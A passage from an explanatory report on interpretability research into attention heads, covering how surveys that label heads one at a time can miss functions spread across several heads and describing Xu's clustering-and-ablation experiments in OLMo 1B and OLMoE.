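The list can omit a function even when the attention has a label. Oskin compared the 16 heads that read distant content with a rule that finds the earlier passage sharing the longest run of words with the current one. The heads attended to the place the rule selected only about half the time. When the two places differed and the heads predicted the model's next word correctly, the words before the two places usually had nothing in common. In one novel, the heads completed "to pay the" with "coach" from "to tell the coach" in the preceding scene. The category "distant content" covers all of this attention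 but does not explain how the heads located the right "the".

### Functions spread over several heads

If a function appeared only when several heads worked together, a survey that examines heads one at a time would leave them all unlabelled or label each for some minor behaviour. As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. The heads that together determine where Claude Haiku 3.5 breaks a line are not an example, because each can be understood alone.

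There is much stronger evidence that many heads can share one behaviour. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) cites work by the interpretability company Goodfire in which single behaviours, such as attending to the previous token, were spread over several heads. A survey can label each of these heads as usual, but removing only one may have little effect.

Xu looked for groups of heads without deciding in advance what the heads should do. The method records how sharply each head focuses its attention on each of 2,000 texts, groups heads that tend to focus on the same texts, and then removes a group together. In OLMo 1B, it found a group of five heads in the first layer. Removing them raised prediction error on the synthetic induction task by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for random groups from the same layer.

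All five heads attend to the current token and already had that label, so this is not the missing example. The evidence that the group matters for induction is also weak, because the model could hardly do the task even before Xu removed anything. Its error was then 9.47, whereas guessing evenly among the 9,900 tokens in these synthetic texts would give 9.20.

OLMoE passes each token through only a few of its many MLPs, called experts. The basic method found no clear groups in this model on ordinary text, so Xu sorted the texts by the experts they used and ran the method on each set separately. These groups matched the known head types more closely than groups found after sorting the same texts randomly, but removing the most promising group improved the model's predictions. Heads that are active together therefore don't necessarily perform a function together. To confirm that several heads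 share a function, researchers would have to show that removing the group harms the function more than removing similar random groups does, and that no head in the group performs it alone.
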